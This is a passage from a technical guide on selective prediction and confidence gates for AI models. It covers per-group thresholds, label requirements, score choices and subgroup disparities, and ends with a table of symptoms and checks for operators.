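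Separate thresholds can also reduce coverage more than the error limit requires. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds by question difficulty with a 10% error limit. For Qwen3-4B, a single threshold gave 85% coverage and 7.0% errors, while separate thresholds gave 48% coverage and 1.8% errors. But when the mix of questions shifted, the single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. The difficulty groups were based on the model's own confidence, so the loss of coverage may differ for groups such as languages or customers.

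Guarantees that cover many groups at once require even more labels. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% in all ten groups, a test needs about 530 accepted cases without an error from each group, instead of the 300 needed for one group alone.

Another option is to change the score. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, compared two scores for image models. When OpenAI's CLIP was tested on bird pictures, coverage of the least-covered group was 13.3 points below average with the first score and 4.2 points below with the second, but the second score raised overall errors by 2.3 points. On another dataset, the second score did not reduce the gap and raised errors in the worst group by 5.4 points. They also mixed random numbers into the first score, which evens out coverage but lets more errors through. On the second dataset, some of these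 mixtures did at least as well as the second score on both measures. A method meant to close a coverage gap should beat this baseline.

An operator may not think to check the groups with the largest gaps in accuracy. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched medical images for subgroups and found accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92, a wider range than among groups defined by recorded patient or scan details. Differences in how common the disease was may explain part of that range. Error rates for small groups are also uncertain. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the group has at least 25 accepted cases, and even 25 cases without an error only put the rate below about 11%.

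### Symptoms and checks

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* divides a gate's shortfall into five sources: unavoidable noise in the cases, a weak model, poor ranking, small samples and changes after release. To distinguish changes after release from the other four, an operator can regularly run the system on the same labelled cases. The system has changed if its scores on those cases change, while the requests have probably changed if the scores stay the same but live results worsen.

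| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage falls at the same threshold | Harder or unfamiliar requests, or a new model, prompt or inference setting that lowers scores | Rerun the fixed set and compare its scores with the old ones. Then compare the mix of live requests by type. |
| Errors cluster at high confidence | Unfamiliar inputs, an overconfident score, or a shared mistake such as a misread instruction | Label a random sample of the highest-scoring actions. Measure ranking and calibration by context, and try a check that uses different evidence. |
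| Reviewers approve everything | Too many safe cases in the queue, fatigue, or too little information in each request | Audit held cases to see how many were right. Insert harmless test cases with known errors and measure how many reviewers catch, early and late in a shift. |
| The threshold swings | Too large a step, late feedback, heavily weighted audit results, or a target stricter than the agent can meet | Replay the log with a smaller step. Compare the timing of the swings with the arrival of feedback, and compare the target with the error rate of the safest cases. |
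| Selective accuracy rises but so does total cost | A gate that acts less often | Compare it with a fixed threshold at equal coverage. |
| One group waits much longer than others | Lower accuracy, or lower scores for equally accurate decisions | Compare false rejection rates by group. Recalibrate the score for that group and test it on new cases. |
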